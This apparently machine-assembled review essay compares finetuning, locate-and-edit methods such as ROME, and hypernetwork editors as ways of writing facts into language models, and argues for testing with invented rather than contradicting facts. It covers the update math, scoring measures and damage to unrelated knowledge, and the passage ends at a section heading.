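# Finetuning on invented facts as a test of how language models learn, compared with model editing and hypernetworks

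## Three ways to write a fact into a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns that the Space Needle is in Seattle, for example, because this fact helps it predict text about the Space Needle. To study how models learn facts, researchers often take a trained model, teach it one more fact of their choosing, and then question it. They can teach the fact by training the model further, by calculating a change to its internal numbers, or by training a second network to predict such a change. All three methods produce a slightly altered model, but a finding about one may not apply to the others.

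### Facts, weights and prompts

Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues), which introduced the editing method ROME, uses the example of the Space Needle as the subject, its location as the relation and Seattle as the object. The paper tests whether a model has the fact by giving it text that expresses the subject and the relation ("The Space Needle is located in the city of") and measuring the probability of the object. The triple is a crude representation because it runs in one direction, from subject to object, and leaves out whatever else follows from the fact, such as that the Space Needle is in the United States.

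Because of that omission, two kinds of success need separate names. Recall means giving the fact back when asked for it directly, in the same or different words. Generalization means answering questions whose answers follow from the fact but did not appear in the training text. Papers on editing often use "generalization" for part of what is here called recall. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, for example, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) say that an editor generalizes if a model taught a new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" also gives it to "Who is the UK PM?". A third measure, locality, is how much unrelated knowledge stays unchanged.

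A language model can hold a fact in its weights or in its prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The prompt is the text the model is currently processing, and a fact placed there is lost when the text is removed. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides methods for updating a model into those that alter the weights and those that supply information from outside, for example through a search engine.

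Models can use a fact differently depending on whether it is in the prompt or the training data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence was in the prompt, but not when they had only been trained on it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports the same gap for syllogisms. Finetuning can also work better than the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get a model to treat any false claim in its prompt the way it treats knowledge from its original training. It compares this method with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all take one claim for granted. The prompt method came close to finetuning on some evaluations and fell short on others, even after special training on many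 such claims.

### Pretraining, finetuning and LoRA

Facts first get into a model's weights through pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each individual weight increases, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

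Finetuning continues training the pretrained weights on a small dataset. If the dataset consists of plain documents, the loss is the same as in pretraining. The amount and variety of text differ, and the weights already encode a great deal of knowledge when finetuning begins.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experimenters use a variant that needs fewer. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and that the product can be added to the original weights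 after training. LoRA limits how complicated the change can be (its rank cannot exceed $r$), but the gradient still determines the change within that limit, so this report counts LoRA as finetuning.

### Where the change goes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers that build up a vector for each token. Every layer adds two contributions to that vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each token by itself: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, which typically makes it four times longer, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring it back to size. Leaving out some normalization, and writing $x$ for the vector that goes in,

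$$m = W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{fc}}\,x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of the first matrix and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of the second.

The right-hand side looks like a memory lookup. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each $k_i$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching $v_i$ is a value that favors the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in these terms. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector $\sigma(W_{\text{fc}}x)$ as the key, the whole output as the value, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ as the store that maps one to the other. Both interpretations describe the same arithmetic, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer either.

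Researchers who want to change a fact mostly change MLP weights, and this choice has some practical support. When Mitchell and colleagues applied their editor to the MLP matrices of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 88% of edits succeeded, compared with 54% when they applied it to the attention matrices. They point out that this may be because the MLP layers hold most of the parameters.

### One notation for all three methods

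A linear layer with weights $W$ maps an input $u$ to an output $z = Wu$. Each method replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, and the methods differ in how they compute $\Delta W$.

For gradient training the answer starts with one token. Let $L$ be the loss and let $\delta$ be its gradient with respect to the output $z$. This is the error signal: it gives the direction in which a change to the output would raise the loss. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$ and affects nothing else in $z$, so the chain rule gives

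$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad\text{or for the whole matrix}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

The gradient for one token is therefore an outer product, a matrix that two vectors determine completely. Mitchell and colleagues built their method on this identity. For a longer text one adds up the outer products of all its tokens, and a single step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

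$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t \delta_t u_t^{\top}.$$

When the changed layer receives another input $x$, its extra output is $\Delta W x = -\eta \sum_t \delta_t\,(u_t \cdot x)$. Each training token contributes its error signal in proportion to the overlap between its input and the new one. If the training input was $(1, 0)$, a new input $(0.8, 0.6)$ receives 80% of the correction, and $(0, 1)$ receives none. At the level of one layer, what a model learns from a sentence therefore spreads to inputs that resemble the sentence's inputs. Whether the answer to a question follows logically from the sentence makes no difference unless the earlier layers happen to give the question and the sentence similar vectors.

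The same holds over a whole course of training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the final weights of a linear layer as its initial weights plus one outer product, error signal times input, for every training input. They note that the algebra dates from the 1960s; their contribution was to apply it to deep networks, though only small ones. I would be cautious about applying it to real finetuning runs. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and LoRA applies the gradient to $A$ and $B$ instead of $W$. The error signals also depend on the weights at the time, so the update from one sentence depends on the updates from earlier sentences.

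A locate-and-edit method such as ROME skips the training. The experimenter picks a layer, finds a key vector $k$ that stands for the subject and a value vector $v$ that makes the model produce the new object, and demands that the changed layer map the one to the other:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,k = v .$$

Many matrices $\Delta W$ satisfy this, and ROME uses a formula to choose the one that disturbs the layer's other associations least. Finding $v$ takes a numerical search, so only the last step of what people call a closed-form edit is closed-form.

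A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. Here $\Delta W = g_\phi(\text{fact})$, where $g_\phi$ is a hypernetwork trained beforehand on many example edits. In MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, the hypernetwork takes the two vectors $u$ and $\delta$ from the ordinary gradient and returns two altered vectors, whose outer product becomes the edit. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) calls the altered vectors a pseudo key and a pseudo gradient, which shows the connection to the key–value picture.

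A gradient step on one token, a ROME edit and a MEND edit for one token all have the same form, an outer product of two vectors. The methods differ in what determines the vectors: the loss on the training text in finetuning, a condition written by the experimenter in ROME, and what the hypernetwork was trained to do in MEND. *PropMEND* (2025) observes that MEND's training encouraged edits to spread only to paraphrases of the edited question.

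### Why researchers do not simply use real facts

People outside the laboratory that built a model usually don't know how often, or in what wording, a given fact appeared in its pretraining data. This makes it hard to study learning by questioning the model about those facts, though that would be more convenient than writing in new ones. Berglund and colleagues had this problem when they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities and then, given the parents, to name the children. The model did much worse on the second task. This fits their claim that models do not learn facts in reverse, but the support is only indirect because they had no access to the training set, and they call any conclusions from it "somewhat tentative".

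Open training data only partly solves the problem of knowing how often a model has seen a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) calls exposure to a piece of knowledge intractable to measure in an enormous corpus. Researchers instead count how often a text names the entity, which may overcount, since a page can mention a person without stating the fact. With invented facts, researchers know the count because they control how often each fact appears. The same paper inserted invented facts at different rates into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters, and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

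Finetuning on real facts makes it hard to separate new learning from what the model already knew. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes that models encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, and proposes that knowledge already in the weights speeds up later learning. If so, a difference in how fast a model learns two real facts may partly reflect how strongly it encoded each one during pretraining. *The Future of Facts* also cites work suggesting that finetuning may mostly teach a model to retrieve knowledge it already had. A model that answers correctly after finetuning on a true statement may therefore have known the fact beforehand.

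An experimenter can avoid this by making the statement up, in one of two ways. An invented fact, such as a claim about a composer who does not exist, is absent from the pretraining text and conflicts with nothing in it. A contradicting fact, such as a false location for the Eiffel Tower, conflicts with something the model has already learned.

### From correcting models to studying them

The first researchers to rewrite facts in transformers used new facts that contradicted the old ones, because their purpose was correction. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) wanted to fix errors such as a model still naming the old holder of the marathon record. For their test, they took triples such as (Della Pia Glacier, continent, Antarctica) and swapped the object for another of the same type, such as Asia. When they used plain finetuning to train only the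 last block of BERT-Base on 32 such changes, accuracy reached 82.5% on the changed facts but fell from about 50% to about 1% on all the others. Limiting how far any single weight could move prevented most of this loss. With the best setting, the model got 78% of the changed facts right and 43% of the rest.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, argued that limiting how far the weights can move is the wrong safeguard, because a tiny change in the weights can change the outputs a great deal. They trained a hypernetwork to predict the weight change, with a constraint on the model's outputs for unrelated inputs. Later that year, MEND scaled the idea to models with more than 10 billion parameters. As an example of an edit its datasets might contain, Mitchell and colleagues describe changing the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley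 to Addis Ababa. With ROME (2022), Meng and colleagues wanted to learn where a model stores facts as well as to change them, but they also evaluated it on what they called counterfactual assertions.

From 2023, a different line of experiments used invented facts to find out what a model does with new information. *The Reversal Curse* is the best-known early example. In its related work section, Berglund and colleagues list closed-form weight updates and hypernetworks as alternatives, and say they preferred finetuning because it "more closely resembles how facts are learned in pretraining", the part of training they hoped to understand. (They mistakenly list MEND as a closed-form update, but it is a trained editor.) Elsewhere in the paper they say that cost kept them from testing pretraining itself, and they list the use of finetuning in its place as a limitation of their main experiment.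 The resemblance is plausible, since both procedures follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, but their experiment does not test it.

Their reason also concerns only the update rule. Their separate reason for making up celebrities was that fictitious people do not appear in the training data. The update rule and the kind of fact can be chosen separately, but the literature has mostly varied them together. The editing papers used special update rules to teach contradicting facts, and the later experiments used ordinary finetuning to teach invented ones. Zhu and colleagues, however, used gradient training on contradicting facts, and the condition $(W + \Delta W)k = v$ does not require the model to have had an earlier answer. A comparison between a finetuning result on invented composers and a ROME result on a relocated landmark therefore changes both the kind of fact and the update rule.

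## Inventing facts that are new and contradict nothing

Experimenters invent facts in several ways, which differ in how much of each statement is made up. Any part that is real brings some of the model's earlier knowledge into the test.

### Kinds of invented fact

One method is to invent both the subject and the object of a fact. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, which gave training sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each part of their dataset had 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each, or 900 short documents. The method scales well, and *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used biographies of 100,000 people. Its drawback is that very little follows from such a fact, because the film is unconnected to anything else the model has learned. A test can cover little more than who directed the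 film and what Barrington directed.

The object of an invented fact has to be real if the test questions draw on the model's other knowledge. If the training text places an invented woman in Lisbon, the experimenter can ask which language her neighbours speak. Her name is the weak point, because names suggest nationality, religion and age. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to turn real facts into imaginary ones, and its instructions included the example "Hamed Habib's religious values strongly emphasize Atheism". A model would probably guess Islam from the Arabic name before any finetuning. An invented fact that agrees with such a guess looks better learned than it is, and one that goes against the guess is a weak contradiction.

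An experimenter can also keep real things and invent the relation between them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes training a model to answer "crab" for Paris and then testing whether it also answers "crab" for Munich. The test is meant to distinguish known facts that support guesses about a new relation, which the paper calls active, from those the model can only recall, which it calls inert. Because the cities are real, anything the model already knows about them can affect its answer. They share a continent and appear in many of the same contexts, so if "crab" spreads from one to the other, that alone doesn't show which shared property the model used.

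Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, kept the real structure of 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, but replaced every noun, adjective and verb with a nonsense word, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". This removes the hints that real names give, but a model may fail because it splits unfamiliar strings into odd tokens and processes them poorly. To limit this problem, they built words of four or five letters from plausible English sounds. They also point out that models readily draw inferences about the same words in a prompt, although they suspect that in a simpler dataset nonsense words interfere somewhat with reasoning over long prompts.

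Another way to use real things is to put them inside a stated fiction, as in "In this novel, the Eiffel Tower stands in Oslo." The fictional frame keeps the sentence from contradicting the tower's real location. But the experimenter doesn't control whether the model attaches the new location to the novel or to the tower. If the model later places the tower in Oslo when the prompt doesn't mention the novel, the experiment has become one about contradicting facts.

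Most researchers now use another language model to write their stories and biographies, and the resulting text has a recognisable style. The finetuned model can then learn to give the invented answers only in text of that style, or treat the content differently altogether. Berglund and colleagues raise this possibility about their invented celebrities. They suggest that a pretrained model, which has surely seen facts stated in both orders, might generalize differently about facts that GPT-4 generated.

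Instead of inventing facts, researchers can use events from after the model's training cutoff. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) suggests using facts from 2024 for models trained on data up to 2023. Real facts come in natural wording and have real consequences to ask about. However, a model can sometimes predict them (a scheduled election, a film announced years ahead), and many recent facts replace old ones. For example, the name of a new prime minister contradicts what the model learned about who holds the office.

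In practice, an invented fact can be almost, but not completely, free of contradictions. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the example premise that heavy rain causes a boy named Timmy to eat vegetables. There is no text about Timmy to contradict this, but a model probably has a weak expectation that rain does not make children eat vegetables. The paper therefore suggests treating added information as a milder form of conflict.

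### Checking that the model does not know the answer

The obvious check is to ask the test questions before training. Researchers on model editing often omitted it, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, measured what this cost them. They put the questions from three common editing datasets to Llama2-7B, first unedited and then after several kinds of update. The accuracies, in percent, were:

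| Dataset | Unedited | After ROME | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | 47.40 | 97.37 | 100.00 |
| ZsRE | 37.49 | 96.86 | 100.00 |
| WikiBio | 61.35 | 95.91 | 100.00 |

On WikiBio, a reader who saw only the score after ROME would credit the edit with 96 points, when it had added about 35.

Huang and colleagues then built a dataset without this flaw. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata, dropped those with more than one correct object, turned the rest into questions, and kept only the ones a given model got wrong, which left 12,619 for Llama2-7B. The ranking of methods changed on the new dataset. One variant of finetuning that had scored close to 100% on the older datasets scored only about 60% on two of the three models. But when they asked about the same facts in other words, or as yes-or-no questions, the unedited models still got some of them right. Asking a single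 question before training is therefore a weak check, and it is better to use every wording that the later test will use.

Experiments on contradicting facts need the opposite check, that the model gave the old answer before training. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. Before this training, the model answered only 30.0% of the original facts correctly across all the test prompts, so it had no reliable old answer to contradict for many of the altered facts.

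A model can also guess correctly without knowing the fact, if a name happens to suit a description. Pairing names and descriptions at random leaves such hints in place but ensures that they point to the right answer no more often than chance. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions for the celebrity dataset of Berglund and colleagues, and that the experimenters then paired them at random to avoid conflict with the pretraining text and contamination from it.

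### Scoring a model that may know a little

Exact match, the strictest measure, counts an answer as correct only if the model produces the expected string, which favours short answers. On facts trained in the same order as the question, Berglund and colleagues' finetuned GPT-3 scored 96.7% when given a description and asked for the name, but 50.0% when given a name and asked for the description. They attribute part of the gap to names being easier to match exactly.

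A more sensitive measure compares probabilities. For a description $d$, its correct name $n$ and a random other name $n_r$ from the dataset, one computes

$$\log P(n \mid d) - \log P(n_r \mid d)$$

and averages over all facts. Before training the average should be close to zero. After training, a positive average means that something about the fact has reached the weights, even if the model never produces the name. Berglund and colleagues used this comparison to support their negative result. If their models had learned a faint trace of the reversed fact, it should have appeared as a slightly higher probability for the correct name, and neither of two statistical tests found one.

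Mean rank extends the comparison to many alternatives. The experimenter lists $n$ possible answers, orders them by the probability the model gives each one, and notes the position of the correct answer, counting the most probable as 0. If the model knows nothing, the correct answer is equally likely to be at any position, so the expected rank is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)}{n} = \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

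With 20 options, a mean rank of 9.5 is chance and 0 is perfect knowledge. When each option is the correct answer to exactly one question, general preferences among the options cancel out. A model that ignores the question and always ranks Paris first, London second, and so on down a fixed list will place the correct answer once at every position, so its mean rank will be exactly 9.5.

A multiple-choice test can mislead if finetuning has made some options more likely than others regardless of the question. Lampinen and colleagues tested reversed celebrity facts with four options, the correct name and three random others, so guessing should score 25%. Their plainly finetuned model scored near zero. For some celebrities the training sentences had ended in the name, and the model always preferred those names, whatever the description. They chose the wrong options more carefully in their nonsense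 dataset, where each one was a property that the training text assigned to another category, so a familiar-looking answer was no more likely to be correct.

The format of the question can affect results as much as the choice of measure. Lin and colleagues finetuned six chat models on celebrity facts and tested each fact with an open question and a four-option multiple-choice question. On facts trained with the description first, the models scored 85 to 94% when openly asked for the name that matched a description. When they had to choose from four names, they scored 22 to 31%, which is about chance. Someone using only the multiple-choice test would have concluded that training had failed.

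### A worked example: twenty residents

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model that learns where people live can also infer which language they hear around them. She chooses 20 cities with 20 different main languages, including Hanoi, Lisbon and Warsaw, makes up 20 names, and pairs them at random. One draw might put Tomasz Velderin in Hanoi and Linh Orvane in Lisbon. If each name suggests a different city on the list, a random draw will match one person, on average, to the city their name suggests. About 8% of draws will match three or more, and she can check whether hers is one of them by counting the matches.

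She then writes 30 sentences for each person, 600 in all: "Tomasz Velderin lives in Hanoi", "Tomasz Velderin takes the bus home across Hanoi every evening", and so on. None of them may mention Vietnam or Vietnamese, because the language question would then test recall. Before and after training she asks these questions:

| Question | What it is for |
|---|---|
| In which city is Tomasz Velderin's home? | Recall in a new wording |
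| Which language do most of Tomasz Velderin's neighbours speak? | Generalization by a two-hop question |
| Which language do most people in Hanoi speak? | Whether the model has the second fact at all |
| In which city is Marek Solvane's home? (a name she never trained) | Whether the model now names a trained city for anybody |
| In which city is the Space Needle? | Locality |

For the language question, she ranks the 20 languages. Under random pairing, the correct language's mean rank over 20 people varies around 9.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a value below 7 would be unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose the mean rank falls from 9.6 before training to 4 afterwards, but the model's first choice is right for only three people. Exact-match accuracy would be 15%, which would look like failure, but the mean rank would show that the trained facts affect the model's answers, even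 though they don't usually determine its first choice.

A second copy of the original model is a useful further control. She trains it on the same names, cities and sentence patterns, but redraws which name goes with which city. Any effect of the names, the cities or the writing style should appear in both copies, so only learning the pairing itself can make the first copy favour Vietnamese for Velderin and the second favour the language of his newly assigned city.

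### What a contradiction adds to the task

If the experimenter moved the Eiffel Tower to Oslo instead, the model would have two jobs, to store the new answer and to suppress the old one. The gradient shows the difference. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. For the usual loss, the error signal for each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j ,$$

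where $y_j$ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. Take a simplified case in which the model gives each of 20 cities a probability of 5% as Velderin's home. The signal for Hanoi is $0.05 - 1 = -0.95$, which pushes its score up, and each of the other 19 cities receives a slight push down of 0.05. For the Eiffel Tower, let Paris start at 99% and Oslo at 0.1%. Now Oslo receives $-0.999$ and Paris alone receives $+0.99$. Half of the correction goes into unlearning one strongly held answer. Oslo also starts about 6.9 points of score behind Paris, since $\ln(0.99/0.001) \approx 6.9$, while Hanoi starts level with its rivals.

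If a model fails after such training, it may never have stored the new location, or it may have stored it and still be giving the old one. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng and Chen, 2026) tested multi-step reasoning with updates that conflicted with what models had already learned, and found both kinds of failure. Models did not take up the updated facts faithfully, and they also reasoned badly with those they had taken up. Giving a model the updated facts could even make it perform worse than giving it none. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, finetuning raised accuracy to about 90% when the premises added information, but accuracy stayed near the 50% baseline when they contradicted earlier knowledge. Those premises were in the prompt, so this result shows how models use facts but not how well they store them.

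The other difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answers to the follow-up questions. Hase and colleagues treat model editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. New information unrelated to earlier beliefs is the easiest case, because the agent can just add it. When the information contradicts earlier beliefs, the agent has to give some of them up, and philosophers have no single accepted theory of which ones. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where he or she would live. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock.

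Editing datasets usually make this worse by supplying only a prompt and a new answer. A model given only the statement that the Space Needle is in London could reasonably infer that someone moved the tower, that London has a second one, or that the statement is false. A test of generalization needs one right answer, and the invented fact that Velderin is in Hanoi provides one, because Velderin must then be in Vietnam.

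Invented facts reduce this problem but don't remove it. In one example from Hase and colleagues, scientists discover a species and report that it is a vertebrate, which is a new fact that contradicts nothing. Experts could disagree about how likely a model should then think it is that the species is venomous, and there is no agreed way to combine their answers into one label. An experimenter who uses invented facts still has to pick questions whose answers almost certainly follow from those facts.

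### Damage to unrelated facts

The arguments so far concern how to read the test, but Clemente and colleagues make a stronger claim, that contradicting facts harm the model in a way that new facts do not. They used CounterFact, the dataset of about 17,000 facts and false alternatives that Meng and colleagues introduced for ROME. They first trained a model on 2,000 facts and tracked how well it retained them through later training. They then trained it on 1,000 more facts that did not conflict with the first set. In the contradicting runs, they added a third stage of training on 10, 100 or 1,000 statements that contradicted facts from the second stage. The contradicting statements were unrelated to the original 2,000 facts, so any loss of those facts was a side effect. They averaged the results over five ways of splitting the facts.

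With ordinary finetuning of all weights, GPT-2 small gave these results:

| What the model learned last | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new facts | about 93% |
| 10 contradicting facts | 10.7% |
| 100 contradicting facts | 23.8% |
| 1,000 contradicting facts | 18.2% |

In all the contradicting runs the model learned at least 99% of the new statements. Freezing most of the network didn't help. Clemente and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their gradients in earlier training and updated only the least used ones. When they trained 20,000 such neurons on new facts, the model kept more than 98% of the old ones, but when they trained the same number on 1,000 contradictions, it kept 7.7%. With 8,000 neurons and 10 contradictions, it kept 91% of the old facts but learned only 2% of the new ones. On the same task, ROME preserved 89% of the old facts after 10 contradictions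 and 15% after 1,000, and it never inserted more than 30% of the new answers.

The contrast also appeared in the larger GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with both full finetuning and LoRA. GPT-2 XL lost much of its old knowledge even in settings where it failed to learn the contradictions. The finding that new facts do little damage to old knowledge is less certain for large models. Clemente and colleagues warn that 2,000 facts are a small part of what a large model knows, so new facts may have done unmeasured damage.

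The LoRA runs are evidence against the idea that extra training caused the damage to old facts. The runs with contradicting facts did have a third stage that the other runs lacked, and with full finetuning the models needed twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn contradicting facts as to learn new ones. But the LoRA runs used the same settings for both kinds of fact, and the models still got worse at recalling old facts after training on contradictions, even though they learned the contradictions less well.

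The result for 10 contradictions is harder to interpret. The paper reports less damage with fewer facts, which is true of the runs where only selected neurons could change. But in the runs that changed every weight, 10 contradictions did more harm than 1,000. Training repeatedly on 10 sentences could push a small model toward a few answers even if those sentences contradicted nothing. Ruling this out would require a run with 10 new facts, but Clemente and colleagues used the small batches only for contradictions.

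Two features of the design also limit how far the result applies to invented facts. The contradicted statements were ones the model had just learned in finetuning, whereas most editing experiments contradict something from pretraining. The "new" facts in the training runs also seem to come from CounterFact, whose entries mostly concern real people and places. A separate experiment used invented facts, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan".

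In that experiment, Clemente and colleagues tested whether a support vector machine, a simple and standard classifier, could tell familiar, new and contradicting statements apart before the model trained on them. They ran each statement through GPT-2 small, computed the gradient without applying it, and summarized each layer's activations and gradients by their mean, spread and quartiles. The classifier was 94.7% accurate with the pretrained model and 99.5% accurate with a model finetuned on the familiar facts, compared with about 33% for guessing. Using only output probabilities worked about as well, with 98.3% and 97.8% accuracy respectively.

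These scores probably overstate how well the method detects novelty. GPT-3.5 was told to write imaginary facts as far as possible from the originals, and it produced sentences such as "One can reach the Floating Academia of Zephyria by navigating through the Cloud Realms." A classifier could pick out many of the new statements by their fantasy vocabulary alone. Telling familiar facts from contradicting ones is a fairer test, because those statements share subjects and style.

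### Newer models

Finetuning on changed facts can also severely damage knowledge of unrelated facts in models newer and larger than GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication on current models in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They finetuned recent models with LoRA on 100 changed facts at a time, then asked questions that the model had previously answered correctly and that shared no entity with the changes. When the changes came from CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9% of these questions wrong and Gemma-4-31B got 76.5% wrong.

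These results don't show that contradiction is the cause. With 100 changes from another dataset of altered facts, MQuAKE-CF, the Qwen model again lost 89.7%, but the Gemma model lost only 9.3%. Both datasets contradict what the models learned, so something else must explain why Gemma's losses differed so much between them. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original answers on 100 well-known facts while learning the changes, Qwen's loss on MQuAKE-CF fell from 89.7% to 41.4%. The damage therefore depends a good deal on the training method, as it did in the early experiments on BERT.

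Zhang and colleagues confirmed the harm that Clemente and colleagues reported, but they had no runs with invented facts and so did not test the comparison. Their main finding was that changing a fact tended to spread more errors when many other facts in a large graph pointed to the same object, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. Contradicting facts are usually about well-known things, while an invented composer of an invented symphony is connected to nothing, so a comparison between the two varies popularity as well as contradiction, and either could explain a difference in harm. Invented residents of real cities would make a better match, since Paris is the same popular object whether the subject is Velderin or the Louvre.

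*FABLE* (2026), which introduced an editing method for longer texts, reports a milder outcome. It edited Llama3-8B with two conflicting descriptions of each of 100 subjects, and the scores fell only slightly compared with non-conflicting edits. But the conflict was between two edits, and the scores measured how well the model reproduced the edited text, so the effect on unrelated knowledge remains unknown.

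An experiment on a current model would settle much of this if it used equal numbers of invented and contradicting facts, equally popular objects and the same number of training steps, but none seems to have been published. For now, the claim that contradicting facts are far more destructive rests mainly on results from GPT-2 and GPT-J. The case for using invented facts to test learning doesn't depend on that claim. Even if contradicting facts did no harm to other knowledge, the model would still have to suppress an old answer, and the follow-up questions would lack clear correct answers.

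### The objection that revision is the real problem

People who maintain language models mostly want to change what the models already say, such as by correcting a mistake, replacing an outdated office-holder or removing something private. One objection to testing only facts that contradict nothing is that it leaves out the hard part of this work. Hase and colleagues make points that support this objection, though they are criticizing model editing. They complain that nearly all editing evaluations turn true answers into false ones, and they cite earlier work which found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. They prefer tests on errors that a model is known to make. By that standard, teaching a model about an invented composer is even further from practice than editing it to put a real landmark in the wrong place.

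Whether a model can learn a new fact and whether it can revise an old one are separate questions, and a test that mixes them can't settle either. If a new fact contradicts what the model already learned, and the model then fails to combine the new fact with an old one, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the earlier answer. Inventing residents avoids this problem, but a good result with them doesn't show that the same training would correct a real error.

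The distinction between learning a new fact and revising an old belief is clearer for the experimenter than for the model. Finetuning uses the same update rule for both, and Hase and colleagues doubt that models have any learned procedure for revising beliefs, since neither pretraining nor later tuning requires them to absorb changes in the world over time. They also mention evidence that models sometimes give more weight during finetuning to sources that have proved informative. If models have no such procedure, revising is just learning under worse conditions, and results on invented facts might indicate an upper limit on how well corrections can work.

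Researchers can also use invented facts to study how models revise what they have learned. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely. Because they had written the rules of that world, they could compute exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit and compare the model with it. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones. A design that needs less training would start from an ordinary pretrained model, teach it that Velderin lives in Hanoi, and later teach it that he has moved to Warsaw. The experimenter would then know how often the model had been trained on the old answer, and the follow-up questions would have clear answers.

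## How a finetuned fact is stored and retrieved

After training on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a language model can often name the language people speak in John Doe's city, although the sentence mentions no language. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) traces how the network produces this answer. Using invented residents made the tracing easier because, before training, the model ranked the possible answers about them no better than chance. Any information the finetuned model has about John Doe must therefore lie in the difference between the old and new weights.

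### From the sentence to the weights

Feng and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer, so the training signal from this sentence is the error in the probability of "Tokyo" after "John Doe lives in". The signal reaches every layer directly at the last token, "in". It also reaches "John" and "Doe", because attention has carried information from the name into the vector at "in".

Each MLP matrix then changes by a sum of outer products, one for each token, as in the formula for a gradient step. The outer products for two tokens matter most. In the early and middle layers, the one for "Doe" makes the network add something Tokyo-like to the vector for this name. In the late layers, the one for "in" makes the network produce "Tokyo" when the vector at the end of the prompt represents something like "the place where John Doe lives".

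The test prompt is "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", which treats the city he lives in as the city he is from, though the two can differ. The name's vector in the early layers again resembles the one from training, so the first change takes effect. But the prompt ends in "speak", whose vector is probably quite different from the training vector at "in", so the second change should do little. To answer "Japanese", the network has to retrieve Tokyo at the name and convert it to a language in later layers.

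### Three roles and three scores

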